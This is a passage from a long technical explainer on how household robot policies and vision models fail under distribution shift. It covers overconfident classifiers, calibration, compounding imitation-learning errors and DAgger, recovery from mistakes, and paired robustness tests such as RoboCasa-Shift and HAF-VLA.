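Their experiments are closer to the robot's situation. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on pictures from other collections. Its average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10's own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 74% on photographs of classrooms. None of the ten labels was right for a house number or a classroom. A network that gave every label the same probability would have had a confidence of 10%.

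Confidence fell on the unfamiliar pictures, but a robot that ignored answers below some confidence threshold would probably still accept many wrong labels. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, an older design, give almost equal probabilities to all labels when an input is far from their training data, because their scores shrink towards zero as the distance to the training examples grows.

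They also tried training ordinary networks to give even probabilities on images of random noise. This reduced the average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%. Average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look like those in CIFAR-10 but show different kinds of things. A cat on a carpet looks much more like a rug on a carpet than like random noise, so this training might do little to help the robot.

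### Calibration under increasing shift

A robot could use an imperfect classifier more safely if the confidence at least matched the accuracy. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin, $\text{conf}(B_s)$, with the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_s)$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\big|.$$

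Suppose a classifier gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 57 are right, and 40 answers with 90% confidence, of which 20 are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in the first group and exceeds it by 40 percentage points in the second. The second group makes up 40% of the answers, so the calibration error is $0.4\times 40=16$ points. The four-label classifier is always wrong on pictures of cats, so its calibration error on them equals its average confidence.

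*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured how calibration changes as images differ more from the training data, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the intensity rose. The table gives the calibration error of ResNet-50 models on distorted ImageNet pictures, in percentage points, with quartiles taken across the distorted versions.

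| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same constant, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out images. It worked well for small shifts, but the calibration error rose significantly as the shift grew. A constant chosen on clear pictures may not suit blurred ones. Temperature scaling also cannot remove the effect that Hein and colleagues proved, because the top score's lead over the others still grows without limit after every score is divided by a constant.

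An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. If they disagree about an unfamiliar image, the average is less confident than the individual networks. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, but they need about five times the computation for every frame, which matters on a battery-powered robot.

Good calibration is also not enough. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but the robot can't use that confidence to tell a cat from a rug.

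Newer models have similar trouble. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. When the images were blurred and misleading documents were added to the questions, the models' accuracy fell from 92.5–94.2% to 41.3–59.9%, and their calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16 to 30 points. But the documents did more damage than the blur, so a robot that reads no documents should lose less accuracy. In text-only models, *CALIBER* (2026) found that training specifically for calibration also improved it on some subjects outside the training data, but did not eliminate the gap.

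### Does the example still apply?

The four-label classifier has no label for cats, but many current systems accept whatever labels a user types. One of the best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on images and captions from the web. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, does the same for each candidate label, and chooses the label whose embedding is closest to the image's. A developer can add "cat" to the list of labels without retraining the model.

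*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, with no extra training, scored 97.1% with a calibration error of 3.4 points on a benchmark of cat and dog breeds, which should be harder to tell apart than a cat and a rug.

CLIP still applies softmax to the labels it receives. If the developer supplies only "rug", "cushion", "toy" and "shoe", CLIP will label the cat as one of those, just as the older classifier did. A vision-language model that writes its own answer avoids this, unless the software around it replaces that answer with one from a short list.

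Many robot policies now start from models trained on web data, and the web is full of cats. A robot built on one of these models is unlikely to lack the concept of a cat, so the 2016 example, taken literally, is out of date for it. The harder problem for such a robot is recognising the animal in the pictures its own camera takes. The original failure is still possible in a cheaper robot with a small fixed-label classifier.

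Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on a small wheeled robot that imitated a vacuum cleaner. The robot's camera was close to the floor and had a partly blocked view. When they put a dog near the robot, GPT-4o identified the dog and advised against cleaning because the robot might hurt it and the noise might scare it.

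This is nearly the opposite of the case of the washed pet, but the test was easy in some ways, because Abbo and colleagues had told the model to look for people and pets, and the dog was moving. They observed the robot in one living room and did not measure how often it was right.

CLIP may be less accurate on rarer pets, such as ferrets and tortoises, which appear on the web far less often than cats. Neither the breed benchmark nor the living-room test included either animal. CLIP's accuracy varies greatly with the subject. In the comparison where it scored 97.1% on pets, it scored 63.8% on satellite images, though these differ from household photographs in many ways besides being rarer.

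A familiar animal can also become harder to recognise in a new setting. Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, explain that distributional shift moves CLIP's image embeddings but not its label embeddings, so the closest label may no longer be the right one. They estimated the movement from unlabelled pictures of the new setting and subtracted it, which raised CLIP's average accuracy by 4 to 5 points across a range of image collections.

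### Darkness, blur and partial views

Darkness can cause a much larger loss of accuracy. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two models of about two billion parameters each, small enough for a consumer device. Each model had to choose among four names for the food in a photograph. Ferdous then degraded the photographs in six ways.

Motion blur made little difference. Qwen2-VL-2B got 93% right with the strongest blur, compared with 99% on the original photographs. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, the model's accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The accuracy of the other model, SmolVLM, fell from 97% to 42%. A robot that cleans in the evening might meet similar conditions, but the test used artificially darkened pictures of food, with only about 100 for each condition.

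The darkness hardly affected Qwen2-VL's confidence. Ferdous had the model write a confidence figure with each answer. The average was 87% on the darkest pictures, where most answers were wrong, and stayed between 87% and 90% across all conditions.

Ferdous also measured confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. He scored each measure by the chance that it gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On photographs with strong glare, the confidence figure the model wrote scored 0.69 and the word probabilities scored 0.91. The model gave about 13 wrong answers on these photographs and only about one on clean images, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In severe darkness the word probabilities scored 0.62, which could be chance. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the picture reaches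 the model, because neither measure gives a reliable warning afterwards.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred images in seven steps and found that many of the models' answers stayed the same throughout, even when the outlines of objects had disappeared. The models often answered instead of reporting that the image was unreadable. Some of these answers probably came from the wording of the question. If a robot's software asks "Which rug needs cleaning?", the question implies that there is a rug.

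A sleeping cat may also be half under a sofa, so a low camera captures only a curve of fur. The robot could drive round for another look, but the model must then recognize the fur seen from the door and the paw seen from the window as parts of one animal. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that both open and proprietary models struggle to match objects between views and to combine information from them. Extra pictures may therefore help less than expected.

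### Confidence stated in words

A model's stated confidence may be an unreliable safeguard, even though it is easy to read and requires no access to the model's internals. The nearly constant figure from Qwen2-VL could be a quirk of one small model or one prompt, but Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found a related problem in the newer Qwen3-VL-4B and in a version trained for better calibration.

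In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model describes an image, reasons about it, gives an answer and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers replaced the description with a different one and left the rest unchanged. The original model's confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases, compared with 82–90% for the version with calibration training. When they hid all of the description, reasoning and answer from the models, confidence was higher than when they hid three quarters of it.

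The models often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Their reported confidence did not systematically fall after these phrases, so a robot could write a paragraph questioning whether the grey shape is a rug and still report a confidence of 9 out of 10. These tests used mathematical problems with pictures, so household scenes might give different results.

The calibration training came from *VL-Calibration* (2026), which scores confidence in what the model sees separately from confidence in how it reasons. A manual review in that paper found that most confident wrong answers came from visual details the model had misperceived or invented. In the cat's case, if the model's description already contains a "grey rug", the answer will be wrong even if all the reasoning that follows is sound.

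### Recognising the cat and still hitting it

A robot can also identify an animal correctly and still move around it as it would around a cushion. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, tested this in simulated kitchens. They placed one of 18 obstacles near the robot's route. Six were living, including a baby, a dog and a cat; six were fragile; and six were robust, such as cushions and boxes. They kept the room and route the same while changing the obstacle, to measure whether the robot gave living things more space and moved more slowly and smoothly near them.

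The score runs from −1, when the order of caution is always reversed, to 1, when it is always right. A robot that ignores what the obstacle is should average 0. When Qwen3.5-9B only had to choose a distance and speed for each obstacle, its choices scored 0.98. When it had to write the whole navigation program, the distances and speeds in the program scored 0.45, and the robot's movement scored 0.38.

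Asking for the distances and speeds separately raised their score back to 0.97, but the movement still scored 0.39. The program applied the lower speed inside a zone around the obstacle, but the distance it had chosen kept the robot outside that zone, so the robot never slowed down. When Bae and colleagues had the model choose the distance first and then fit the zone to it, the movement score rose to 0.58, though the robot reached its goal in 96.5% of runs instead of 99.5%.

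The VLAs, which output movements directly, did much worse. The four VLAs avoided all collisions in only 41–58% of the runs where they reached the goal. More explicit instructions did not help. One VLA reached the goal without a collision in 38.7% of runs when it received only the destination, and in 34.7% when the instruction also included the name of the obstacle and directions to slow down and keep its distance.

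Bae and colleagues queried the image-and-text model inside another VLA, GR00T N1.5. Robot training had left this model unchanged. The distances and speeds it gave scored 0.57, so it encoded some of the relevant knowledge. The VLA's movement scored −0.60, though that figure comes from only 6 of the 35 combinations of room and route. All these results come from simulation and from fairly small models. Larger models might do better, but within the sizes tested, a larger model did not consistently improve both caution and collision avoidance.

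Instructions raise a similar problem. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that homes contain pets, children and hot surfaces, and cites tests in which household agents did not reliably refuse openly dangerous instructions. An agent may recognise the bread and the stove and still put the bread on the stove and turn the stove on.

A robot that recognises cats but moves carelessly near them may need examples of how to move around an animal, or a rule that connects the label "cat" to a speed limit. Distributional shift could still be part of the cause, since a VLA can learn what cats look like from the web and how to move from demonstrations in rooms without cats. A developer who keeps the camera images can ask the image-and-text model what was on the floor. If the answer is "a cat", the fault probably lies between recognition and movement.

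## How one mistake leads to more when a robot acts

A robot's mistakes affect what its camera captures next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next one. Suppose a robot is wiping a table and its arm drifts three centimetres to the left. The next image shows the sponge right beside a glass. If the people who demonstrated the task always kept the sponge clear of the glass, the training data contain no such image. The policy is then more likely to make another error, which takes the arm somewhere even less familiar.

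This happens faster when the robot mistakes a cat for a rug. Once the robot touches the cat with a wet sponge, the cat runs, and no demonstration of rug cleaning includes that.

A policy therefore partly determines its own deployment distribution. In the notation used so far, $p^*$ depends on the policy as well as the home, so it changes whenever developers retrain the policy. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks the IID assumption. The assumption fails even if the customer's home is identical to the training home.

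### Copying an expert

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations. For a household robot, the expert is usually a person who operates the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the actions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each image as an input and the expert's action as its label. The training distribution $p_0$ therefore consists of situations the expert gets into, and in few of these has anything gone wrong.

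A policy can therefore have low error on held-out demonstrations and still fail when it controls the robot. In the LessWrong post *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a University of Toronto student describes a simulated household robot that had a low held-out loss but mostly jittered in place. The policy had learned the shortcut of continuing whatever movement the joints were already making. This works for almost every moment of a demonstration, because the person has already started the movement, but a policy in control has to start the movement itself. The student's team fixed the problem by hiding the joint positions in some of the training examples.

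Ross and Bagnell proved how bad the mismatch can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the policy departs from the expert's action in situations the expert gets into. Let the task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Then

$$J(\text{policy})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon.$$

Until its first error, the policy is in the same situations as the expert, so the chance of any error during the task is at most $T\epsilon$. After an error, the policy may be in a situation that its training data do not cover, where it could incur the full cost at every step, for a total of $T$. Multiplying the largest chance by the largest total cost gives $T^2\epsilon$.

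Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed what changes if the policy has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches by itself. The bound becomes

$$J(\text{policy})\le J(\text{expert})+u\,T\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The policy now makes about $T\epsilon$ errors, and each costs at most $u$. For an arm that has drifted, $u$ is small, because an expert can bring it back within seconds. If the robot has knocked the glass off the table, no expert can undo that. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

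As an illustration with invented numbers, let $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=1{,}000$, and let errors be independent. The chance of at least one error is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. If the robot never recovers, every step from the first error onwards is bad, and the expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\big(1-0.999^{t}\big)\approx 368.$$

The expected number of mistakes is 1 if the robot recovers at once and about 10 if each recovery takes ten steps. Task length also matters much more if the robot does not recover.

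| Steps in the task | Chance of any error | Bad steps, no recovery | Bad steps, instant recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 |

When a task is ten times as long, a robot that recovers from each mistake immediately takes ten times as many bad steps, while one that never recovers takes about 75 times as many.

A task of 1,000 steps is short for a robot. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest in simulated household tasks, the robot takes 30 steps per second, so 1,000 steps last about 33 seconds. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) gives an average of 6.6 minutes for the 2025 tasks.

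### Small errors in continuous movements

The proof treats each action as either right or wrong, but a robot arm moves by continuous amounts, so its policy is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the total error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable and would settle down if left alone. The growth comes from the feedback loop between the system and an imperfect policy. For example, if an error of one millimetre grew by 1% per step, it would reach 2.7 millimetres after 100 steps and, if nothing blocked the arm, 21 metres after 1,000.

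This is again a worst case, and theorists do not fully agree on how to avoid it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) interprets the theory as showing that no change to the learning procedure can rule out exponential growth in errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* offers preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid it. It also finds that errors do not compound when the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations.

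In action chunking, the policy outputs a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out all of them before the policy processes another image. The Toronto team compared this with replanning at every step and averaging the recent plans. With chunks of 50 actions, success on navigation tasks rose from roughly 30% to 100%, though the post doesn't give the number of runs. The student's explanation is that a policy with no memory kept choosing actions that conflicted with its earlier ones. The drawback of chunking is that the robot moves for about two seconds without using its camera, which is long enough for a cat to walk in front of it.

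### DAgger

Ross and colleagues also proposed a way to train the policy on the situations it reaches by itself. They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", and it works as follows:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and developers train a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. The robot runs this policy, errors included, and records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken there.
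4. Developers add the new labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. They repeat the process from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies a bound that grows with $uT\epsilon$. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $uT$, so longer tasks need more rounds. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so it doesn't directly apply to a VLA.

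Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. With ordinary imitation, extra laps by the human expert did not improve the kart's driving, because the laps were very similar and none included a recovery from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 training rounds and never did after 15.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The ordinary policy therefore had no examples of Mario standing right against an obstacle, and he often got stuck there. DAgger collected examples of this position, and later policies learned to get out of it. A household robot pressed against a sofa is in a similar situation.

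The method takes a lot of work when the expert is a person. The planning program could label 5,000 situations per round for 20 rounds, but a person would have to judge each one. Step 2 is also physically risky, because the robot has to run a policy that developers know is bad. In a game, the kart returns to the track, but in a kitchen the robot may break some glasses in the early rounds, and nobody should run those rounds near a cat. DAgger allows the expert to control some of the steps in early rounds. Ross and colleagues recommend this partly because early policies waste data on situations that better policies will never reach.

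### Human corrections in current systems

Robot developers now often let the expert take over instead of labelling recordings afterwards. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes this method for a robot that folds clothes. An operator watches the robot and takes full control when it gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state, then guides it back to a good one. The system records the operator's actions during these interventions, and developers train the final policy on the data from all rounds. This reduces labelling and risk, but someone has to watch the robot constantly and react quickly.

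A few corrections can greatly improve a robot's success rate. *FlowDAgger* (2026) reports tests on eight tasks with two real robot platforms, using 5 to 20 corrected episodes per task. Ten corrected episodes raised success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80%, and five raised success at stacking glassware from 26% to 76%. Twenty raised success at plug insertion only from 60% to 72%, a difference that could be chance with 30 attempts per figure.

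*Pixel-UMI* (2026) shows why one round of corrections may not be enough. When the robot folded a box and hung up a jacket, its average progress through the task rose from 7% to 51% after one round and to 80% after two. Each round got the robot further into the task, where it made errors that nobody had been able to correct yet. These figures measure how much of the task the robot completed, so its rate of full success may be lower.

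Physical Intelligence (2025) trained $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. The company reports that on some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

Corrections for a whole range of chores are harder to collect. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) returned failed attempts in the BEHAVIOR simulator to the moment of failure and had a person steer the robot out of it. For setting up a coffee station, 70 such corrections raised the average score from 0.267 to 0.367 out of 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also had coding agents write recovery scripts, which raised success at turning on a radio from about 50% to 60–75%. Writing and checking the scripts took too long for 100 tasks, and training the main policy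 for longer produced most of the same improvement without them.

### The lava world

A policy that learns by trial and reward trains on the situations its own actions lead to, so it doesn't have the mismatch that DAgger repairs. It can still fail badly if the world changes after training. Leike and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with the "lava world", a grid on which an agent must cross a bridge between areas of lava. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step, and stepping into lava ends the attempt.

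The researchers trained agents with Rainbow and A2C, two learning methods well known at the time, for a million steps on one layout, then tested them with the bridge moved up or down one cell. The average score fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, even with the worst quarter of the training runs excluded. Some agents ran straight into the lava. Others kept bumping into the same wall until the attempt timed out, because each bump left them in the same place with the same input.

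Like the agent that ran past the moved coin, these agents had learned the wrong rule, something closer to "follow this exact route" than to "go around the lava". Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, called the results unsurprising because nobody had designed these agents for the problem. Training on many layouts would also have made the test much easier. The lava world is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how small a change can make an agent fail. The remedies proposed in 2017 were a policy that senses the lava and steers around it, and one that keeps as far from the lava as possible in case it moves. For a cleaning robot, the second would mean staying well away from an animal.

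### Do trained robots recover by themselves?

A robot that could recover from its mistakes would need fewer corrections, but the demonstrations it learns from seldom show how. When operators failed at a step while recording the BEHAVIOR demonstrations, the simulator went back to the start of that step. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, who won the 2025 challenge, found that small deviations from what the recordings showed often made the robot freeze or move at random.

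In one common failure, the gripper closed on empty air. The policy had been trained on almost no examples of reopening it, so the robot got stuck. The winners added a handwritten rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage of the task where it was never closed in the training data. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where failed grasps were common.

Some robots recovered from mistakes without such rules. The 2025 winners saw no recovery in policies trained on one task, but a policy of the same design trained on all 50 tasks sometimes picked up fallen objects or reopened an empty gripper. The Toronto student also reports that, after training on 22 tasks, the robot backed away from a failed grasp and tried again, and changed its angle after hitting a door frame.

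Neither team reports how often this happened. The winners call recovery "a key factor" in improving their model, but also say that reopening the gripper was rare and did little for overall success. They ran no systematic comparisons, and the Toronto team's final score was only 1.78%. The robots may have had examples to copy, because the 2026 procedure for labelling the BEHAVIOR demonstrations includes a rule for retries, which suggests that a few recordings contain them.

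*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports how often policies recovered from failures in real tabletop tasks, such as sorting objects by colour. The best policy, π0.5, recovered from 31% of the failures where recovery was possible, and the worst, SmolVLA, from 3%. The samples are small. For example, a policy called ACT scored 6%, which is 2 recoveries out of 31. Each policy also faced only the failures it had caused, so some policies may have had easier failures to recover from. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) addresses this by starting policies from deliberately disturbed states, such as with an object out of place.

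Recovery seems to improve when developers collect data for it. In tests for *RePO-VLA* (2026), a person disturbed real robots once per attempt by moving an object, getting in the way or making something slip. With four times the original amount of recovery data, RePO-VLA's success rate under disturbance was 55 points higher than π0.5's. That result covers only two tasks, and with the original amount of data, the full method did not consistently beat a simpler version of itself.

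Another approach is to use a larger general-purpose model. In 2026, Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 of the BEHAVIOR tasks to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which checks the result of each movement and plans again if it failed. The agent averaged 0.639 on these tasks, against 0.108 for the trained policy. They had chosen the tasks partly because the agent did better on them in trials, and it had practised each one beforehand in a simulator that could restore saved scenes. An attempt typically took 17 times longer than real time, and the simulation paused while the model planned its next move, whereas a cat in a real home would keep moving.

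Making a robot better at recovering from failed grasps could make things worse for a pet. Trying again is useful when the robot has dropped a towel, but if it has mistaken the cat for a towel, it would treat the cat's escape as a failed grasp and try to grab the cat again.

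## How much household robots lose when conditions change

If a robot fails to wash a lettuce in a dim kitchen, it might have failed in a bright one too. To measure how much worse the robot does in dim light, researchers run the same task twice, change only the light, and compare the results.

### How a paired test works

The simplest way to measure the effect of dim light is to give a robot 80 attempts in ordinary conditions and 80 in dim light, then subtract one success rate from the other. But some attempts are harder than others, because an item such as lettuce may be at the front of the counter in one kitchen and behind a pan in another. If more of the hard kitchens happen to be in the dim group, dim light will look more harmful than it is.

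A paired test matches each attempt in changed conditions with one in ordinary conditions, using the same kitchen, the same objects in the same places and the same instruction. A simulator can reproduce this setup exactly, because it can restore a saved scene. The policy may still behave differently in the two runs by chance, since many vision-language-action models (VLAs) start from random numbers when they compute a movement. Researchers can remove this source of difference by giving both runs the same random seed.

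The robot may succeed in both runs of a pair or fail in both. It may also succeed only in ordinary conditions (a lost run) or only in the changed conditions (a gained run). With $N$ pairs, the loss in success rate is

$$\frac{N_{\text{lost}}-N_{\text{gained}}}{N}.$$

Lost and gained runs can cancel out, so a loss of zero doesn't mean that the change had no effect.

### RoboCasa-Shift

*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, in simulated kitchens. The four tasks were putting a pan in the sink to soak, rinsing the sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. Each task had 20 starting scenes. The model attempted every scene once in ordinary conditions and once in each of 12 changed conditions, for a total of 1,040 runs.

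The researchers changed the conditions in four ways, each at three levels. They dimmed the lights, rotated the cameras that were not on the robot's wrist, moved the robot's starting position, or blurred all the camera images. They chose the levels before running the policy on them, so they could not pick ones that gave a striking result.

In ordinary conditions the policy succeeded in 59 of 80 runs, or 73.8%. The table shows what happened after each change.

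| Change | Success rate | Runs lost | Runs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights at 80% | 72.5% | 7 | 6 |
| Lights at 60% | 76.2% | 5 | 7 |
| Lights at 40% | 71.3% | 10 | 8 |
| Cameras rotated up to 2° | 73.8% | 4 | 4 |
| Cameras rotated up to 6° | 55.0% | 21 | 6 |
| Cameras rotated up to 10° | 60.0% | 18 | 7 |
| Start moved by about 2 cm and 2° | 66.3% | 14 | 8 |
| Start moved by about 5 cm and 5° | 58.8% | 19 | 7 |
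| Start moved by about 10 cm and 10° | 47.5% | 24 | 3 |
| Weak blur | 55.0% | 22 | 7 |
| Medium blur | 22.5% | 44 | 3 |
| Strong blur | 0% | 59 | 0 |

Blur reduced performance the most, and at the strongest level the robot never completed a task. A greasy lens might have a similar effect in a real kitchen. But the levels aren't comparable between kinds of change, so the table doesn't show that blur is generally worse than a badly placed camera. A camera rotated by 90° would presumably have been as bad as the strongest blur.

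Moving the starting position farther caused a larger average loss, although the loss at 2 cm could be due to chance. The losses varied widely between tasks. Success at rinsing the sink fell by 25, 40 and 55 percentage points at the three distances, while success at soaking the pan fell by 5, 20 and 5. Each task had 20 pairs of runs, so a different result in one run would change a figure by 5 points.

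A camera rotation of up to 6° did more harm than one of up to 10°, but the two success rates differ by only 4 runs in 80, which could easily be chance. The result would otherwise be surprising, because the researchers turned the camera in the same direction at all three levels for a given scene, so the largest rotation just went further. For the pan task alone, the loss grew with the rotation, from 0 to 25 to 35 points.

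The 10° result also shows the benefit of pairing. Wang and colleagues give this loss a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 25 points. If the same two success rates had come from two unrelated sets of 80 runs, the usual formula would give an interval of about −1 to 28 points, which includes zero, so they could not have ruled out that the rotation had no effect.

### When the average stays the same

Rotating the cameras by up to 2° left the success rate unchanged at 73.8%, but 8 of the 80 runs changed result. Four successes became failures and four failures became successes. The dimmest lighting changed 18 results, leaving two fewer successes overall.

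The gained runs more likely came from slight changes the rotation made to the robot's movements than from any benefit of a crooked camera. A small change can decide the outcome when the robot only just holds on to a bowl or only just drops it. A new random seed might also change some results, even in an unchanged kitchen. The researchers showed that the seed affects the robot's actions, but they did not measure how many results it would change.

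These reversals matter more to an owner than to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that looks only at the average would conclude that a 2° camera rotation is harmless, but an owner whose kitchen resembles one of the four lost runs would find that the robot stops working after somebody knocks the camera.

### How far the robot gets before it fails

Wang and colleagues also examined the lost runs, which the robot failed in changed conditions although it had succeeded in ordinary ones. They divided each task into two or three milestones and recorded the first one the robot missed. For washing lettuce, the milestones were turning on the water, starting to wash the lettuce and washing it for long enough.

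Weak blur and the 6° camera rotation each lowered the success rate by 18.8 points. With weak blur, 8 of the 22 lost runs (36%) failed before the first milestone, compared with 4 of 21 (19%) for the rotation. With so few runs, this difference may not be real. The trend for blur is much clearer, as this share rose to 59% with medium blur and 100% with strong blur.

An early failure may be better for a household than a late one. A robot that never turns on the tap leaves the kitchen roughly as it was, but one that fails halfway through may leave the water running. The milestones can't show this directly, because the researchers counted each one as complete once the robot reached it, even if the robot later undid its work.

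### What RoboCasa-Shift leaves out

Wang and colleagues began with 16 tasks that GR00T N1.5 had been trained to do and kept only the four where it succeeded in at least 12 of 20 ordinary runs. It failed all ten attempts at getting toasted bread and succeeded in two of ten at preparing coffee.

This selection makes sense because a policy that succeeds 20% of the time can lose at most 20 points. But it means the results apply only to tasks the policy does fairly well. For most of the 16 tasks, an owner's main problem would be that the robot often fails in ordinary conditions.

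The same requirement ruled out SmolVLA, which succeeded in 1 of 40 ordinary runs, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, which succeeded in 2 of 40. On a separate set of 24 tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 2 of 240 runs. The results for changed conditions therefore describe a single policy, and another might cope better with blur and worse with dim light. All the runs took place in simulation.

### A chair in the way and a table moved 30 centimetres

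Tests on real robots tend to have fewer runs and looser controls than tests in simulation, because every run takes time and researchers cannot restore a real room as exactly as a simulated one. In *HAF-VLA*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested two policies on humanoid robots that walk around a room and do chores. They compared their own method, HAF-VLA, which plans the robot's walking before its arm movements, with π0.5, which they had trained on the same demonstrations.

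The researchers made five changes, one at a time, and ran each policy ten times in each setting. In the laundry task, where the robot carries clothes from a bed to a washing machine, they put an office chair that was not in the training data near the robot's path. In the box task, where the robot carries a box from a bed to a table, they moved the table by 30 cm, dimmed the lights or used a smaller box. In a third task, fetching clothes from a drying rod, they moved the robot's starting position back by 20 cm.

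| Change | HAF-VLA before | HAF-VLA after | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar chair near the path | 66.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| Start moved back 20 cm | 53.3 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 36.7 |
| Dim lighting | 86.7 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Smaller box | 86.7 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| Table moved 30 cm | 86.7 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 40.0 |

These scores are points earned as a percentage of the maximum, not success rates. A run earns up to 15 points in steps of 5, for example 5 for lifting the box, 5 for reaching the table without a collision and 5 for putting the box down on it. A robot that always lifted the box and then walked into the table would score 33% without finishing the task.

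Ten runs contain 30 such steps, so each step is worth 3.3 percentage points. The loss for HAF-VLA in dim light is therefore one step in one run. The chair made each policy fail eight more of the 30 steps, a loss that is less likely to be chance but still comes from only ten runs.

The chair is the change most similar to the case of the pet, because it was an unfamiliar object unrelated to the task. It reduced HAF-VLA's performance more than any other change did. Gu and colleagues do not explain whether the robots bumped into the chair, took a worse route or went to the wrong place. A chair is also easier to deal with than a cat because it doesn't move.

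### Better scores with no measure of the loss

Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *WLA³*, a study from the Chinese retailer JD, tested policies on a real robot doing six tabletop tasks, such as putting an eraser on a shelf and throwing rubbish in a bin. They changed the placement of objects, the lighting or the tablecloth. Averaged over the three changes, their WLA³ policy succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for π0.5.

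Liu and colleagues don't report success rates for unchanged conditions, so we can't calculate how much either policy lost. WLA³ may have scored 95% in those conditions and lost 13 points, or scored 82% and lost almost nothing. Liu and colleagues also don't report the number of runs or separate results for the three changes. A policy could do well on average because it handles new tablecloths and lighting, but still do badly when objects move.

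The three components that distinguish WLA³ accounted for 9.8 points of the JD policy's advantage over π0.5. The other 5.9 points came from differences between π0.5 and a basic version of the policy, which lacked those components and reached 72.1%.

In both real-robot studies, researchers compared their own method with a version of π0.5 that they had trained themselves, and they had more reason to get good results from their own method. Settings can greatly affect a model's score. When Gu and colleagues tripled the number of refinement steps π0.5 used to compute each movement, its score on the unchanged box task fell from 70 to 30, a larger drop than any of their five changes in conditions caused. They suggest that slower computation may be part of the reason.

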